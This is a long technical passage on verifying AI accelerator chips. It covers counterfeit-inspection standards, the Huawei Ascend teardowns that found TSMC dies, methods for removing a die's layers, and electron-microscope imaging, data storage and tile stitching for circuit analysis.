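Remarking can be hard to detect from the die because manufacturers often sell one die as several products. They test each die, disable the parts that do not work and sell it at the grade it reaches. If a dealer prints the name of the expensive version on the cheaper one, the die still has the right markings, size and floor plan. Reading the fuses and testing the chip electrically can expose the fraud, which is another reason to do both before opening the package with acid.

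A recycled chip is even harder to detect because its die came from the real maker, matches every trusted chip and would match the layout file on every layer. The evidence is mostly on the package: sanded plastic, a second layer of print, replaced solder or heat damage from removal. Unsoldering a sample from a working machine causes some of the same damage, so unused spares are better for this check. The serial number may reveal an earlier sale to a different customer, and some accelerator modules store a record of past memory faults. Transistors slow slightly with age, but new chips of the same type also differ in speed, so the analyst would need the factory's original measurements of that chip. For most buyers the danger is early failure, which a clean circuit analysis does not rule out.

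### Inspection standards and their sample sizes

The SAE AS6171 family of standards covers counterfeit detection. SAE International's *AS6171 Test Methods Standard; General Requirements, Suspect/Counterfeit, Electrical, Electronic, and Electromechanical Parts* (2016) applies when a buyer has decided to use parts that came from a broker or have no documented path back to the maker, or has other grounds for suspicion. ERAI, an organisation that tracks suspect parts, lists a master document and 11 test documents, each sold separately. A buyer who orders "testing to AS6171" without naming the tests leaves much of the scope undefined.

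PJLA's checklist follows the revised master document, AS6171A. The laboratory starts with the cheapest, easiest and most effective tests, and must inspect the outside of the parts even if the contract omits this inspection. If the buyer has not assessed the risk, the laboratory must run at least the test sequence for moderate risk. The sampling plan has one table of minimum sample sizes for lots of more than 200 parts and another for smaller lots. Neither allows any failures. A single suspect part halts the testing, and the buyer decides whether to continue with a larger sample or with every part. The plan's series of sample sizes comes from an appendix to the US Defense Logistics Agency's *Integrated Circuits (Microcircuits) Manufacturing, General Specification for* (MIL-PRF-38535). The agency has since replaced revision L of this specification, dated December 2018.

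Two of the standard's reporting rules are especially useful to a buyer. The laboratory must disclose whether it compared the parts with an authentic sample, with datasheet limits or only with one another. It must also list the counterfeit defects that its tests did not cover or covered poorly. A report that omits either disclosure does not meet the standard.

IDEA-STD-1010, from a trade association of independent distributors, covers only the visual inspection of parts bought on the open market and does not help identify a die.

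SAE International warns against confusing its method for opening suspect parts with the destructive physical analysis in MIL-STD-1580, which checks whether a production lot is well made. The latest version of that standard in the American National Standards Institute's catalogue is MIL-STD-1580D(1), the US Department of Defense's *Destructive Physical Analysis for Electronic, Electromagnetic, and Electromechanical Parts*. Some resellers still offer revision C, from October 2019, so a contract should name the revision.

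Lilani and colleagues give the sample size in MIL-STD-1580 as 2% of the lot or five parts, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of 30. A lot is a set of parts with the same part number and date code. The sample is therefore five parts for a lot of up to 250 and 30 parts for a lot of 1,500 or more, so an operator with 10,000 identical accelerators of one date code would destroy 30. Lilani and colleagues recommend doubling the sample for parts that are not on the military's lists of qualified products, which would include practically every commercial accelerator.

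Few buyers of expensive parts use samples that large. The standard permits smaller samples for costly or scarce parts if the responsible board or the project's own rules allow it, and according to Lilani and colleagues, the most common sample is one to five parts. NASA's *S-311-M-70, Destructive Physical Analysis* also allows smaller samples for small purchases. Brusse lists proposals for larger samples, including a minimum of three parts and tripling the sample when a purchase mixes three production lots. All these sample sizes come from quality control, where a process fault tends to affect many parts in a lot, whereas substitution may affect only a few.

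### The Ascend teardowns

The best-documented case of a laboratory opening AI accelerators to find out who made the dies involves Huawei's Ascend processors. US export controls restrict Huawei's access to advanced chips, so the manufacturer's identity had legal and political consequences.

The first public evidence about the 910B came from die photographs posted by an online chip enthusiast. Tom's Hardware used them for the dimensions and core counts given above and reported a belief that SMIC had made the die. A photograph of the whole die is much better evidence of the design than of the factory. The new die was much larger despite having fewer cores, which plausibly pointed to a less dense process than TSMC's, but a redesigned core can also take up more room.

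In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for paying clients, found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's latest AI chip, the 910B (Fortune, 2024). Huawei replied that it had not produced chips through TSMC since the export rules changed. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* reports that Huawei also said the 910B did not exist, and argues that Huawei could not possibly have slipped so complex a design past TSMC through an intermediary.

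Evidence from outside the laboratory soon pointed to an intermediary after all. TSMC, which had stopped shipping to the customer involved on October 11, told Taiwan's government about the incident. Republic World's *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor* (2024), a Reuters report, identified the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die in the 910B. Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei. In TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024), Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

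In August 2025, TechInsights (2025) announced that it had released its first analyses of the next model, the 910C, to subscribers. It had studied the package and die of the 910B the year before. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported the main findings on the 910C that October. TSMC had made the compute dies in multiple samples, and the memory was an older type from Samsung and SK Hynix.

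Outsiders cannot check the measurements because the detailed reports are for subscribers only. The strongest public support is TSMC's reply, quoted in Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*. TSMC did not dispute that it had made the die. It said the 910C contained the same die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not one made more recently or with better technology. A manufacturer suspected of breaching export rules would be unlikely to admit making the die if it could credibly deny it.

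The distinction mattered to TSMC, because a new die would have meant that shipments had continued after October 2024. A die's design and process do not show how long before the halt it left the factory, or how many parties handled it afterwards. Opening a handful of packages also cannot show how many dies Huawei obtained, so the published figures must rest on other evidence. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Huawei acquired two million through shell companies, and Notebookcheck says it obtained enough for nearly three million Ascend chips.

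The samples also don't establish who made the dies in the rest of the Ascend processors. Bloomberg refers only to "at least some" of them, and Notebookcheck describes SMIC as a producer of the 910C too. Both foundries may well have supplied dies for products with the same name, in which case the owner of a particular 910C would have to open it to find out which foundry made its dies.

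## Removing the layers without losing the evidence

Identifying a die, as in the Ascend teardowns, takes photographs and perhaps a single cut, but checking its circuit requires exposing every layer in turn. If a layer is damaged, or the operator grinds through it, the evidence in that layer is lost for that chip.

### Starting from the wiring or from the back

Removing layers from the wiring side is easy at first, because the top wires are the widest and thickest on the die and a light microscope is enough to follow progress. The finest wires and the transistors come last, after each earlier step has left the surface a little more uneven.

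A laboratory working from the back of the chip first has to remove the silicon, which is 400 to 1,200 µm thick according to Douglass and Godin (2023) in *Whole-Chip Delayering for Failure Analysis and Quality Assurance*. It then reaches the transistors, the finest wires and finally the thick upper wiring. In *Steps Toward Computational Guided Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits*, Principe, Asadizanjani and colleagues prefer this order because it exposes the densest layers while the surface is most uniform. It also spared them the usual polishing down to about the fifth metal layer. The thinned silicon also shows its doping, the added impurities that determine a transistor's type.

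Working from the back also suits the face-down dies of an AI accelerator. If only the cells matter, the laboratory can stop once it has imaged them, as Puschner and colleagues did. Starting from the wiring side is better when the suspicion concerns the upper wiring. Forensic laboratories have also taken an interest in working from the back. *Backside Delayering of Integrated Circuits for Digital Forensic Analysis* (van der Biezen, Fukami and colleagues, 2026) comes from the Dutch and Swedish national forensic institutes.

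### One chip for the cross-section

The cross-section that identifies the manufacturing process also shows the operator how much of each layer to remove and which chemical to use. Karadağ and colleagues report that laboratories often sacrifice a chip at the outset to make this cross-section.

*A Sample Preparation Workflow for Delayering* (Patel, Baur and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team from Battelle, a US research organisation, and the Air Force Research Laboratory delayered a 45 nm chip with 24 layers. The top metal layer was aluminium, 2,225 nm thick. The copper wiring below it became thinner towards the transistors, to 136–175 nm in the lowest four layers. The layer that forms the transistors' gates was 65 nm thick. Four insulating materials surrounded the metal. A treatment that suited the top of the chip would have destroyed the bottom, so the team chose a method for each group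 of layers.

### Polishing, chemicals, beams and lasers

Laboratories have six main ways to remove a layer, and usually combine several of them on one chip.

| Method | What it removes | Area treated evenly | Speed | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Metal and insulation together | Most of a die; edges and corners wear faster | Slow, because of repeated inspection | Lowest wiring layers, from about 45 nm |
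| Wet etching | One chosen material | Whole die | Varies with temperature and concentration | Lowest vias, from about 45 nm |
| Plasma etching | Mainly insulation and silicon | Whole die | Varies with gas and power | Copper at any node; layers a few tens of nanometres thick |
| Broad ion beam | All materials at similar rates | Whole die | Minutes to tens of minutes per step | Deep etches, where small differences add up |
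| Focused ion beam with gas | All materials at similar rates | Less than a millimetre across | Minutes per layer for each small field | Whole dies, at any node |
| Laser | All materials | Shown on parts of a die | Far faster than a focused ion beam | The last stretch above a thin layer |

Polishing wears the die down against a rotating plate that carries a pad or an abrasive film. The operator glues the die to a holder, polishes briefly, inspects the surface and polishes again. Douglass and Godin consider only a small area usable afterwards, but they work for Denton Vacuum, which sells a competing kind of machine. *Novel Die Edge Delayering Methodology with Early Defined Lap Stop* (2025) supports their complaint, describing rounded corners and sloping surfaces as a continuing problem in advanced chips. It proposes stopping the polishing early, at one of the thicker layers, and continuing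 with an ion beam.

At 45 nm, Patel and colleagues were limited by the silica particles in their polishing liquid. The particles were 50 nm across, not much smaller than the finest copper features, and could cover or destroy whatever they landed on. On the four lowest wiring layers, soft copper also smeared from one wire to the next. A liquid made for polishing copper reduced the smearing enough for the team to finish those layers. *A New Delayering Application Workflow in Advanced 5nm Technology Device* (Kim, Tsao and colleagues, 2021) describes stopping at exactly the right layer as a major challenge when polishing 5 nm chips by hand.

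Wet etching uses a liquid that dissolves one material and spares the others. It is the cheapest method, but it leaves hazardous waste. Most of these liquids also etch sideways, so they can undercut a structure or seep in from the edge of the die. Patel and colleagues used ferric chloride, which dissolves copper but hardly affects the thin tantalum lining around it, so the lining protected the wires underneath. The microscope image showed a sheet of insulation with empty holes where the vias had been. The method failed on the lowest via layer because the layer was so thin that the holes barely showed, while the tungsten contacts underneath were visible through it.

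In plasma etching, a reactive gas in a vacuum chamber turns the material into vapour. Reactive ion etching also bombards the material with charged atoms, which helps the plasma cut straight down. The operator can control the depth to within tens of nanometres, which is precise enough for an older chip but may be the thickness of a whole layer on a new one. Copper contaminates the chamber. Sandia National Laboratories' *Plasma-based method for delayering of circuits*, a patent application filed in 2023, describes using two plasmas with different gases until the next metal layer appears.

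A related method uses xenon difluoride vapour and needs no plasma. The vapour etches silicon quickly but leaves silicon dioxide, a common insulator on chips, almost untouched. Patel and colleagues give a theoretical rate of 40 µm a minute, so the vapour could in principle remove the 70 µm of silicon they left on the back of their chip in under two minutes.

A broad ion beam is a stream of charged argon atoms, 5 to 20 cm wide, that knocks material off the whole die at once. Douglass and Godin explain that the beam wears away different materials at rates within about a factor of two of each other, whereas a chemical may remove one material thousands of times faster than another. Tilting the die removes the remaining difference. In their test, aluminium and silicon dioxide wore away equally fast at an angle of about 70 degrees. The beam can be even to within a few percent, but a 3% variation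 over a 2,000 nm etch is 60 nm, about the thickness of the gate layer in the 45 nm chip. The operator also has to tune the process for each factory and type of design.

A focused ion beam is narrow and scans a small field, and an added gas helps it remove copper and insulation at more even rates. Patel and colleagues removed about 50 nm of material over 0.05 mm² in 10 to 15 minutes. Principe and colleagues treated a much larger field, about 0.8 × 0.8 mm, on a 65 nm Opteron processor and needed 7 to 10 minutes per layer. Covering the whole 17 × 18 mm die would take about 480 such fields, or 56 to 80 hours of beam time per layer, not counting overlap or imaging.

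Automation at least saves labour. *Large Area Automated Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits* (Principe, Russell and colleagues, 2019) reports that such a system ran for up to five days without an operator. These beams can handle small features, and Thermo Fisher Scientific sells the gases and machines for logic chips at 7 and 5 nm, but the size of the die makes the work difficult.

Lasers might save much of that time. In *Rapid Chip Reverse Engineering Using Laser, FIB, and SEM*, Maniscalco, Choi and colleagues use laser pulses so short that they remove material with little heating, and describe the method as orders of magnitude faster than a focused ion beam. The laser cuts to just above the wanted layer, and an ion beam removes the remaining material. After some tuning, the laser exposed a buried metal layer without the ion beam. The published examples are a staircase of different depths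 and views of single metal layers, so it is unclear how evenly the laser could clear a large die.

### Keeping the surface flat

Suppose a wiring layer and the via layer beneath it are each 40 nm thick, on a die 20 mm wide, and the operator removes 80 nm more material at the right edge than at the left. When the left edge has just reached the top of the wires, the right edge is already at the bottom of the vias. An image taken at this point shows wires in the left half and vias in the right half, where the wires have already been destroyed.

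The slope in this example is four parts in a million, which would raise one end of a 100 m football pitch by 0.4 mm. The same slope would hardly matter in the top metal layer of the 45 nm chip, because that layer's thickness is almost 28 times the 80 nm difference.

*Homogenous Delayering* (Kovac, 2023), a talk from the German research institute Fraunhofer EMFT that covered work down to 7 nm, describes removing layers evenly across several millimetres as a challenge at the limits of physics and technology. A slight slope need not ruin the chip if the operator stops often and photographs each part of a layer while it is visible, but this requires many more images.

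Dies are not flat to begin with, which adds to the difficulty. University of Florida's *Lecture 8 sample prep* (2021) describes a 32 × 21 mm die, almost exactly the size of the one in Huawei's 910B, that was 775 µm thick and bowed by about 180 µm. A computer-controlled grinder measured the surface as it worked and followed the curve. As the silicon became thinner, the die relaxed and the bow shrank to about 125 µm. The remaining silicon was between 22.5 and 26.9 µm thick.

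The 4.4 µm difference is impressively small for grinding so large a die, but it is more than a hundred times the thickness of a 40 nm layer, so grinding alone cannot expose the transistors evenly. Xenon difluoride can remove the remaining silicon and stop wherever it reaches the circuit, because it etches silicon but leaves the oxide beneath intact.

### Knowing when to stop

The simplest way to track layer removal is with an optical microscope. Thin insulating films change colour with thickness, as oil on water does, so an experienced operator can judge from the colours how much is left. An electron microscope shows more, but moving the die back and forth between it and the removal equipment takes time.

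Ion-beam machines can measure the material they remove. In the method of Douglass and Godin, a mass spectrometer's copper signal rises when the beam reaches a wiring layer and falls between layers. On a chip with seven copper layers, the operator can program the machine to stop at the third rise, which is the fifth layer counted from the transistors. The signal averages everything under the beam, so a tilted surface blurs the peaks.

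The margin between exposing a copper layer and destroying it is small. In a study for Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, and Thermo Fisher Scientific, Haimson, Dessolier and colleagues tested this on an advanced processor (*Material Analysis of Cu End-Point Detection for Advanced Node PFIB Delayering*). They polished the die down to the fourth via layer, then treated fields of 20 × 20 µm with a xenon beam and gas, guided by the electric current measured at the sample holder. At one ion dose, a thin protective film still covered the copper of the third wiring layer. A 7% higher dose exposed the copper only in some places, which was detectable as small fluctuations in the current. Still higher doses removed the wires completely.

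Memory cells are convenient for testing the dose because they repeat regularly. On an area of ordinary logic, one dose left residue on the metal lines, and a dose 8% higher cleared it. An operator who sets the dose on a memory block may therefore need a different one for the rest of the die.

### A 10 nm chip from the back

The most detailed public account of removing the layers of a whole advanced chip is *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, by DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025). They work for the defence contractor L3Harris and for Varioscale, which makes grinding and milling equipment. Much of the work came from RAVEN, a programme funded by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

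The team first ground the silicon on the back of the die down to less than 5 µm. They inspected the die with an electron microscope at this stage because the doped regions, which help to tell power lines from ground lines deeper in the chip, were still present. Xenon difluoride then removed the remaining silicon, stopping at the insulation trenches that separate the transistors.

The vapour was chosen to dissolve silicon, so it also removed the transistors, whose bodies at 10 nm are thin, unprotected silicon fins. The insulation between the fins survives, so the microscope can still record where they were. Any evidence inside the fins is lost, and a laboratory that wants it has to examine them before this step or use another chip.

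From here on, the team removed the layers by sweeping a beam of argon ions about 200 µm wide over the chip. This beam is much wider than an ordinary focused beam and much narrower than the broad beams of Douglass and Godin. Argon alone removes copper and silicon oxide at different rates and roughens the surface, so the team let in water vapour, which sticks to the surface and slows the removal of each material until the rates match. A wide outlet spread the vapour over a larger area than the usual nozzle would.

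Ultraviolet light showed which layer the beam had reached, because atoms knocked off the surface give off light at wavelengths that depend on the material. One detector measured light from silicon oxide at a wavelength of 250 nm, and another measured light from copper and tungsten at 325 nm. As the beam cut through the insulation, the oxide signal peaked, and then the metal signal rose. Stopping at the first wiring layer above the transistors was particularly effective because that layer was made of tungsten, a heavy metal.

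After photographing that layer, the team milled down to the first copper wires and their vias, and then to the second copper layer. In the memory blocks, individual vias were clear enough for software to stack the images of successive layers. The wires in the second copper layer were intact, but their brightness varied along their length. The team considers such wires difficult, if not impossible, to trace with conventional software, and reports better initial results with AI methods.

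Areas with decoupling capacitors, which store charge to steady the supply voltage, wore away more slowly than their surroundings. Parts of the transistor gates were still there after the surrounding areas were clean. The team attributes this to electric charge that builds up in the capacitors and weakens the ion beam's effect. They have since added a source of electrons to neutralise the charge and expect this to solve the problem, but the article contains no images from the modified machine.

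DiBattista and colleagues call the method highly successful and describe its evenness as nanometre-scale across the full chip. But their main image covers only about 64 × 50 µm, the layers shown end at the second copper layer, and they don't report what percentage of the die came out clean. A buyer who needs every cell checked should ask a laboratory for that percentage for each layer.

### How the work at 45 nm differed

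Four years earlier, Patel and colleagues exposed only one circuit block of about 500 × 100 µm, which handles communication with other chips. They began on the wiring side with diamond film to flatten the uneven aluminium on top, then continued down with finer polishing and ferric chloride. In an earlier project at 130 nm, polishing and wet etching had been enough for the entire chip.

These methods were no longer enough at 45 nm. To expose the lowest vias and the two layers that form the transistors, the team worked from the back of fresh samples, using xenon difluoride vapour and a focused ion beam. The transistors survived because this chip's built-in oxide layer, about 145 nm thick, separated them from the silicon underneath and stopped the vapour. Most chips, including the 10 nm one, have no such layer.

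The two studies therefore differ in method as well as feature size. The 45 nm team could expose most of its layers from the wiring side, by polishing down to the metal layers and etching the vias with ferric chloride. It worked from the back side only for the lowest few layers, over an area small enough for a focused beam. The 10 nm team used one ion-beam process for every layer above the transistors and aimed to cover the whole die. Karadağ and colleagues found only four publications on recovering circuits from chips at 22 nm or below, and none on the newest type of transistor, which manufacturers introduced around 2022.

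### What damage looks like

Bad preparation can leave damage that looks like an attack. Residue from the layer above may look like extra metal or hide an expected via. Removing too much material can leave a gap in a thin wire that looks like a deliberate cut. Smeared copper joins two wires that should be separate. All of these will show up as differences in a comparison with the layout file, and an analyst has to work out which ones the factory made.

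Dust usually has an irregular outline unlike anything a designer would draw, but it still covers the circuit underneath. Polishing particles are harder to deal with because they are close in size to the smallest features. Charging occurs when electrons from the microscope collect on insulating material and cannot drain away, which distorts the image. Karadağ and colleagues note that residue makes charging worse. Cleaning may remove dust or residue if the laboratory notices it in time, but an eroded wire cannot be repaired.

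The best test of a suspicious spot is to look at the same place on a second chip. Dust and scratches fall at random and will almost certainly be somewhere else, while a change in the masks will be in the same position on every chip made from them. The test is less reliable for residue caused by the circuit's structure. The capacitors in the 10 nm study left such residue, and a second chip prepared the same way would probably show it in the same places. To tell this residue from a real alteration, the laboratory has to prepare the second chip differently.

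### Why several chips are used up

A full analysis uses up chips even if nothing goes wrong. The cross-section takes one, and if the laboratory exposes some layers from the wiring side and others from the back, as Patel and colleagues did, it needs at least two more.

Mistakes increase the number of chips needed. Suppose a laboratory exposes each layer well enough 95% of the time, which is an invented figure but not a pessimistic one. With 24 layers, only 29% of chips would yield a good view of every layer. With two chips, the laboratory needs a good view of each layer from only one of them, and the chance of a complete set rises to 94%. This assumes that a failure on one layer does not damage those below and that the two chips fail independently. Neither assumption is quite true, because a slope introduced at the top tends to persist in the layers below. Karadağ and colleagues also conclude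 that perfect results require several samples of the same chip.

Combining images from several chips is safe only if the chips are the same. In a delivery that mixes good and altered parts, the laboratory might image the transistor layer of a good chip and the wiring of an altered one. The combined picture would show a chip that does not exist, and any alteration to the altered chip's transistor layer would go unnoticed. The laboratory should compare the samples with one another before it starts, and its report should list which chip was used for the image of each layer.

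## Imaging a whole die with an electron microscope

Before removing a layer, the operator has to get the microscope settings right and check that the pictures fit together, because the laboratory cannot retake them afterward.

### How the microscope forms an image

The microscope scans its beam across the surface in rows. At each point, the beam knocks electrons out of the material, and a detector measures how many reach it, which sets the brightness of one pixel. A microscope with a single beam records pixels one at a time, so an image with four times as many pixels takes four times as long.

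The operator can form the image from backscattered or secondary electrons. Backscattered electrons are beam electrons that bounce back off atoms in the sample. Heavy atoms return more of them, so copper and tungsten look bright against the insulation, which is mostly made of lighter elements. Karadağ and colleagues report that laboratories prefer this signal for metal layers. Secondary electrons are slow electrons that the beam knocks out of the sample's atoms. They escape only from the top few nanometres, and most easily at edges, so they show the relief of the surface. This signal suits transistor gates, because a silicon gate contains much the same elements as its surroundings but has raised edges.

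Neither signal guarantees a clear picture. *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering* (Botero, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) shows images of a 14 nm chip whose contacts stand out from the metal much less than those on older chips.

The beam's energy determines how deep the electrons go. Botero and colleagues compare images of a doped layer at 5 and 15 kilovolts. The lower voltage shows only the surface, while the higher one also shows the contacts and metal underneath. Operators usually stay at or below 5 kilovolts, because a buried wire that shows through can look like an extra connection.

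The operator also sets the field of view, which is the width of the area in one picture, and the number of pixels across it. Dividing the width by the number of pixels gives the pixel size, so a 40 µm field with 4,000 pixels on each side has 10 nm pixels. The last setting is the dwell time, how long the beam stays on each pixel.

According to Karadağ and colleagues, the best settings differ between instruments even for the same layer of the same chip, so a laboratory has to find its own by taking trial images, preferably where the wiring is densest. If the insulation charges, a thin coat of carbon or platinum can carry the charge away.

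### Choosing the pixel size

The pixel size depends on the smallest feature the analyst must distinguish, which is often the gap between two wires. The Kirin 9030's wires repeat every 32.5 nm, so each gap is about 16 nm across if wires and gaps are equally wide. Pixels of 10 nm are too coarse because only one or two fit in each gap, and many of those also cover part of a wire and come out grey. With 4 nm pixels, the gap is four pixels wide, and the analyst has a fair chance of seeing whether something bridges it. Botero and colleagues report concern about features that span only a few pixels, so even 4 nm leaves little margin.

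Making pixels smaller than the finest detail the beam can resolve does not reveal more detail, so a buyer should ask a laboratory for both its pixel size and its resolution.

A laboratory can use larger pixels for the upper layers, because their wires are many times wider than those in the lowest layers. Doubling the pixel size cuts the imaging time to a quarter. Botero and colleagues mention software that adjusts the magnification to the smallest feature in view.

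### How long one layer takes

The basic imaging time for a layer is

T = (A ÷ p²) × t ÷ N

where A is the area, p the width of a pixel, t the dwell time and N the number of beams. Dividing the area by the area of one pixel gives the number of pixels to record. One square millimetre at 10 nm needs 100,000 × 100,000, or 10 billion, pixels. At 1 microsecond each, a single beam takes 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours.

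The table gives the results for imaging one square millimetre of one layer with a single beam, at 1 microsecond and one byte per pixel.

| Pixel size | Pixels across a 16 nm gap | Pixels to record | Imaging time | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | 0.8 | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| 10 nm | 1.6 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 10 GB |
| 4 nm | 4 | 62.5 billion | 17 hours | 62.5 GB |
| 2 nm | 8 | 250 billion | 69 hours | 250 GB |

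Halving the pixel size quadruples the imaging time. For this reason, *Consideration of arrayed e-beam microcolumn based systems potentialities for wafer defects inspection* (2008) calls electron microscopes quite impractical for inspecting wafers at resolutions below 100 nm. Destructive analysis is more manageable because it covers one die instead of a whole wafer, but it has to repeat the imaging for every layer.

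Real scans take longer than the time calculated from the formula because neighbouring pictures must overlap for software to join them, and the microscope records the overlapping strips more than once. An overlap of 10% in both directions adds about 23% to the number of pixels, and an overlap of 30% doubles it. *Creating High-Resolution Multiscale Maps of Human Tissue Using Multi-beam SEM* describes a scan of 5.7 mm² of human tissue at 10 nm per pixel that recorded over 75 billion pixels, although covering the area once would take only 57 billion.

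The microscope also needs time to move the sample and settle after each move. Botero and colleagues give times for a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 × 1.5 mm. With 20 µm fields, each 2,048 pixels across, and 1 microsecond per pixel, one layer takes 9 hours 22 minutes, 43% more than the 6.6 hours the formula gives. This overhead adds a smaller percentage to slower scans. At 100 microseconds per pixel, the layer takes almost 31 days, 13% more than the formula gives.

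Better electronics can make scanning much faster. Botero and colleagues cite a scan of one square millimetre at 10 nm that took 4.9 hours on a Chipscanner 150, a microscope built for large areas. With a better scan generator, the part that steers the beam, the same scan took 0.7 hours, or a quarter of a microsecond per pixel including all delays.

### What faster scanning costs

Electrons arrive at random, so the count varies from pixel to pixel even on a uniform surface. With 200 electrons per pixel, the random variation in brightness is about 7%. Cutting the dwell time to a quarter leaves 50 electrons and doubles the variation to 14%. When the variation approaches the difference in brightness between metal and insulation, the software starts to misclassify pixels.

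Noise is a bigger problem for vias than for wires. A wire may cover thousands of pixels, so software can average along it to find its edges, but a narrow via covers perhaps a dozen. Botero and colleagues mention a suggestion that imaging noise could hide hardware Trojans, and it would most easily hide a change such as a single missing or added via.

The operator can compensate for a shorter dwell time up to a point with a stronger beam. Electrons repel one another, so putting more of them in the beam widens it and blurs the image. *How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy* adds that a stronger beam can charge the sample and make the image drift.

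Very slow scanning exposes each area to the beam for longer, which can damage the sample and builds up a film of contamination that dims the signal. It also gives vibration and small temperature changes more time to distort the image.

### Microscopes with many beams

Splitting the current among many beams avoids much of this trade-off, because the electrons disturb one another less than they would in a single beam with the same total current. *High-resolution, high-throughput imaging with a multibeam scanning electron microscope* (Eberle, Mikula and colleagues, 2015) describes a microscope in which 61 beams pass through one column and land 12 µm apart in a hexagonal pattern. The beams scan together, each over its own small tile and with its own detector, so one pass produces 61 adjoining tiles that cover a hexagon about 100 µm wide.

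Commercial versions of this design have 61 or 91 beams. ASML's *HMI eScan 1100*, which chip factories use to inspect wafers, has 25. *Morphomics via next-generation electron microscopy* mentions a 64-beam system that detects electrons that have passed through the sample. That system needs very thin slices, so it could not image the surface of a solid die.

Advertised speeds can be higher than those reached in practice. Eberle and colleagues calculate a maximum of 1.22 billion pixels per second for their 61-beam microscope, but their examples ran at 0.18 to 0.72 billion. The fastest was a test chip imaged with 3.8 nm pixels. At that rate, imaging one square millimetre with 4 nm pixels would take about a minute and a half, not counting stage movement. The test chip was easy to image because its structures stood out in relief and had a conductive coating. The microscope also detects secondary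 electrons, while laboratories prefer backscattered electrons for imaging metal. A buyer should ask to see images of a real wiring layer from the same machine.

Long runs are slower still. *Fast imaging of millimeter-scale areas with beam deflection transmission electron microscopy* (Zheng, Own and colleagues, 2024) cites a peak of 1.8 gigapixels per second for 91 beams on brain tissue, and an effective rate of 0.19 gigapixels per second for a 61-beam microscope recording a large dataset. Most of this gap comes from the dwell time, which was 50 nanoseconds in the first case and 200 in the second. Without interruptions, the 61 beams would record 0.31 gigapixels per second, so stage movement, focusing and maintenance took up a little under 40% of the time.

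At the effective rate of 0.19 gigapixels per second, one square millimetre at 4 nm takes about five and a half minutes, compared with 17 hours for the single beam in the table. Eberle and Zeidler (2018), in *Multi-Beam Scanning Electron Microscopy for High-Throughput Imaging in Connectomics Research*, report that a 61-beam microscope imaged about 3 mm² of mouse brain at 4 nm in 20 minutes, or just under seven minutes per square millimetre. Eberle and Zeidler both work for Carl Zeiss Microscopy, which makes the instrument, but the similarity of the two figures is reassuring.

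Adding beams brings diminishing returns because it shortens the imaging but not the stage moves. ASML promises up to 15 times the throughput of a single-beam tool from its 25-beam tool. The long runs also imaged brain tissue, and a chip layer with weak contrast may need a longer dwell time. Multi-beam microscopes have been used on chips, however, including the RAVEN programme's 10 nm chip.

### Storing the pictures

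Imaging all 24 layers of the 45 nm chip described earlier with 4 nm pixels would produce 1.5 terabytes of data per square millimetre. Coarser pixels on the upper layers would reduce this considerably, but overlap and file formats would increase it. The mouse brain section, for example, took 290 GB, or nearly 100 GB per square millimetre, compared with the 62.5 GB given by the formula.

Botero and colleagues warn that multi-beam microscopes could produce petabytes of data in a day. That figure looks too high for current machines. At one byte per pixel, the effective rate of 0.19 gigapixels per second gives about 16 terabytes a day, and even the 91-beam peak rate gives 156 terabytes.

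Software can convert a picture into the outlines of the shapes in it, which Eberle and Zeidler estimate would shrink the data by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The outlines contain only what the software recognised, so if the laboratory deletes the original pictures, nobody can later check whether the software overlooked a faint via. For a security check, the contract should therefore require the laboratory to keep the originals, particularly since the chip itself no longer exists.

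### Joining the tiles

With 40 µm fields, a square millimetre takes 625 images even without overlap, and the mouse brain section took 30,012. The microscope records the stage position for each image, but not precisely enough to align the images. In the human tissue study, the stage was precise to 2 µm, which is 200 pixels at 10 nm per pixel. Software therefore uses the recorded position as a first estimate and refines it by comparing the overlaps between neighbouring images.

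For each pair of neighbouring tiles, the software slides one over the other and calculates how well their patterns of light and dark match at each position. A common measure is normalised cross-correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and close to 0 for unrelated patterns. It ignores overall brightness, which often varies between tiles. The software keeps the position with the highest score.

Small errors accumulate if the software adds one tile after another. If each join is one pixel off, at random in either direction, the last tile in a row will typically be about ten pixels out of place after a hundred joins. The next row will have drifted differently, so wires that cross from one row to the other will no longer meet.

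Global adjustment reduces this drift by considering many overlaps together. *Automated analysis of the visual properties of superconducting detectors* (2025) describes a method that treats the tiles as points and the overlaps as links between them, each with a correlation score. The software keeps the strongest set of links that connects all the tiles, called a maximum spanning tree, so it uses a doubtful match only where no better route exists. Other programs move all the tiles at once to minimize the remaining disagreements.

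The unused links provide a check on the result. The human tissue study had 54,717 tiles and 180,136 overlaps. A tree connects the tiles with only 54,716 links, which leaves more than 125,000 for checking. Each of these closes a loop. For example, moving one tile right, then down, left and up should lead back to the starting point. If it does not, at least one of the four joins is wrong.

### How a bad join breaks a wire

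Image tiles of a chip are hard to stitch together because the circuitry is repetitive. In a block of identical parallel wires, one tile can match its neighbour equally well at several positions. Images of the superconducting detectors have the same problem, and according to the paper on them, the analysis software may report stitching errors as defects in the device.

In images with 4 nm pixels, wires that repeat every 32 nm repeat every eight pixels. If such wires cross from one tile to the next and the software places the right-hand tile four pixels too high, each wire on the left ends opposite a gap. The circuit then appears to have a row of breaks, or opens. If the edges blur a little at the seam, a wire may instead seem to touch two wires on the other side, creating a false short circuit.

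An error of eight pixels is worse because the image looks perfect even though every connection across the seam is wrong. Each wire on the left joins the neighbor of the wire it should meet on the right. A shift along the direction of the wires leaves them intact but can make a via near the seam appear twice or vanish.

Even rare errors of this kind can cause trouble. If one in a thousand of the 180,136 overlaps were wrong, the analyst would have to find about 180 bad joins, each possibly affecting dozens of wires.

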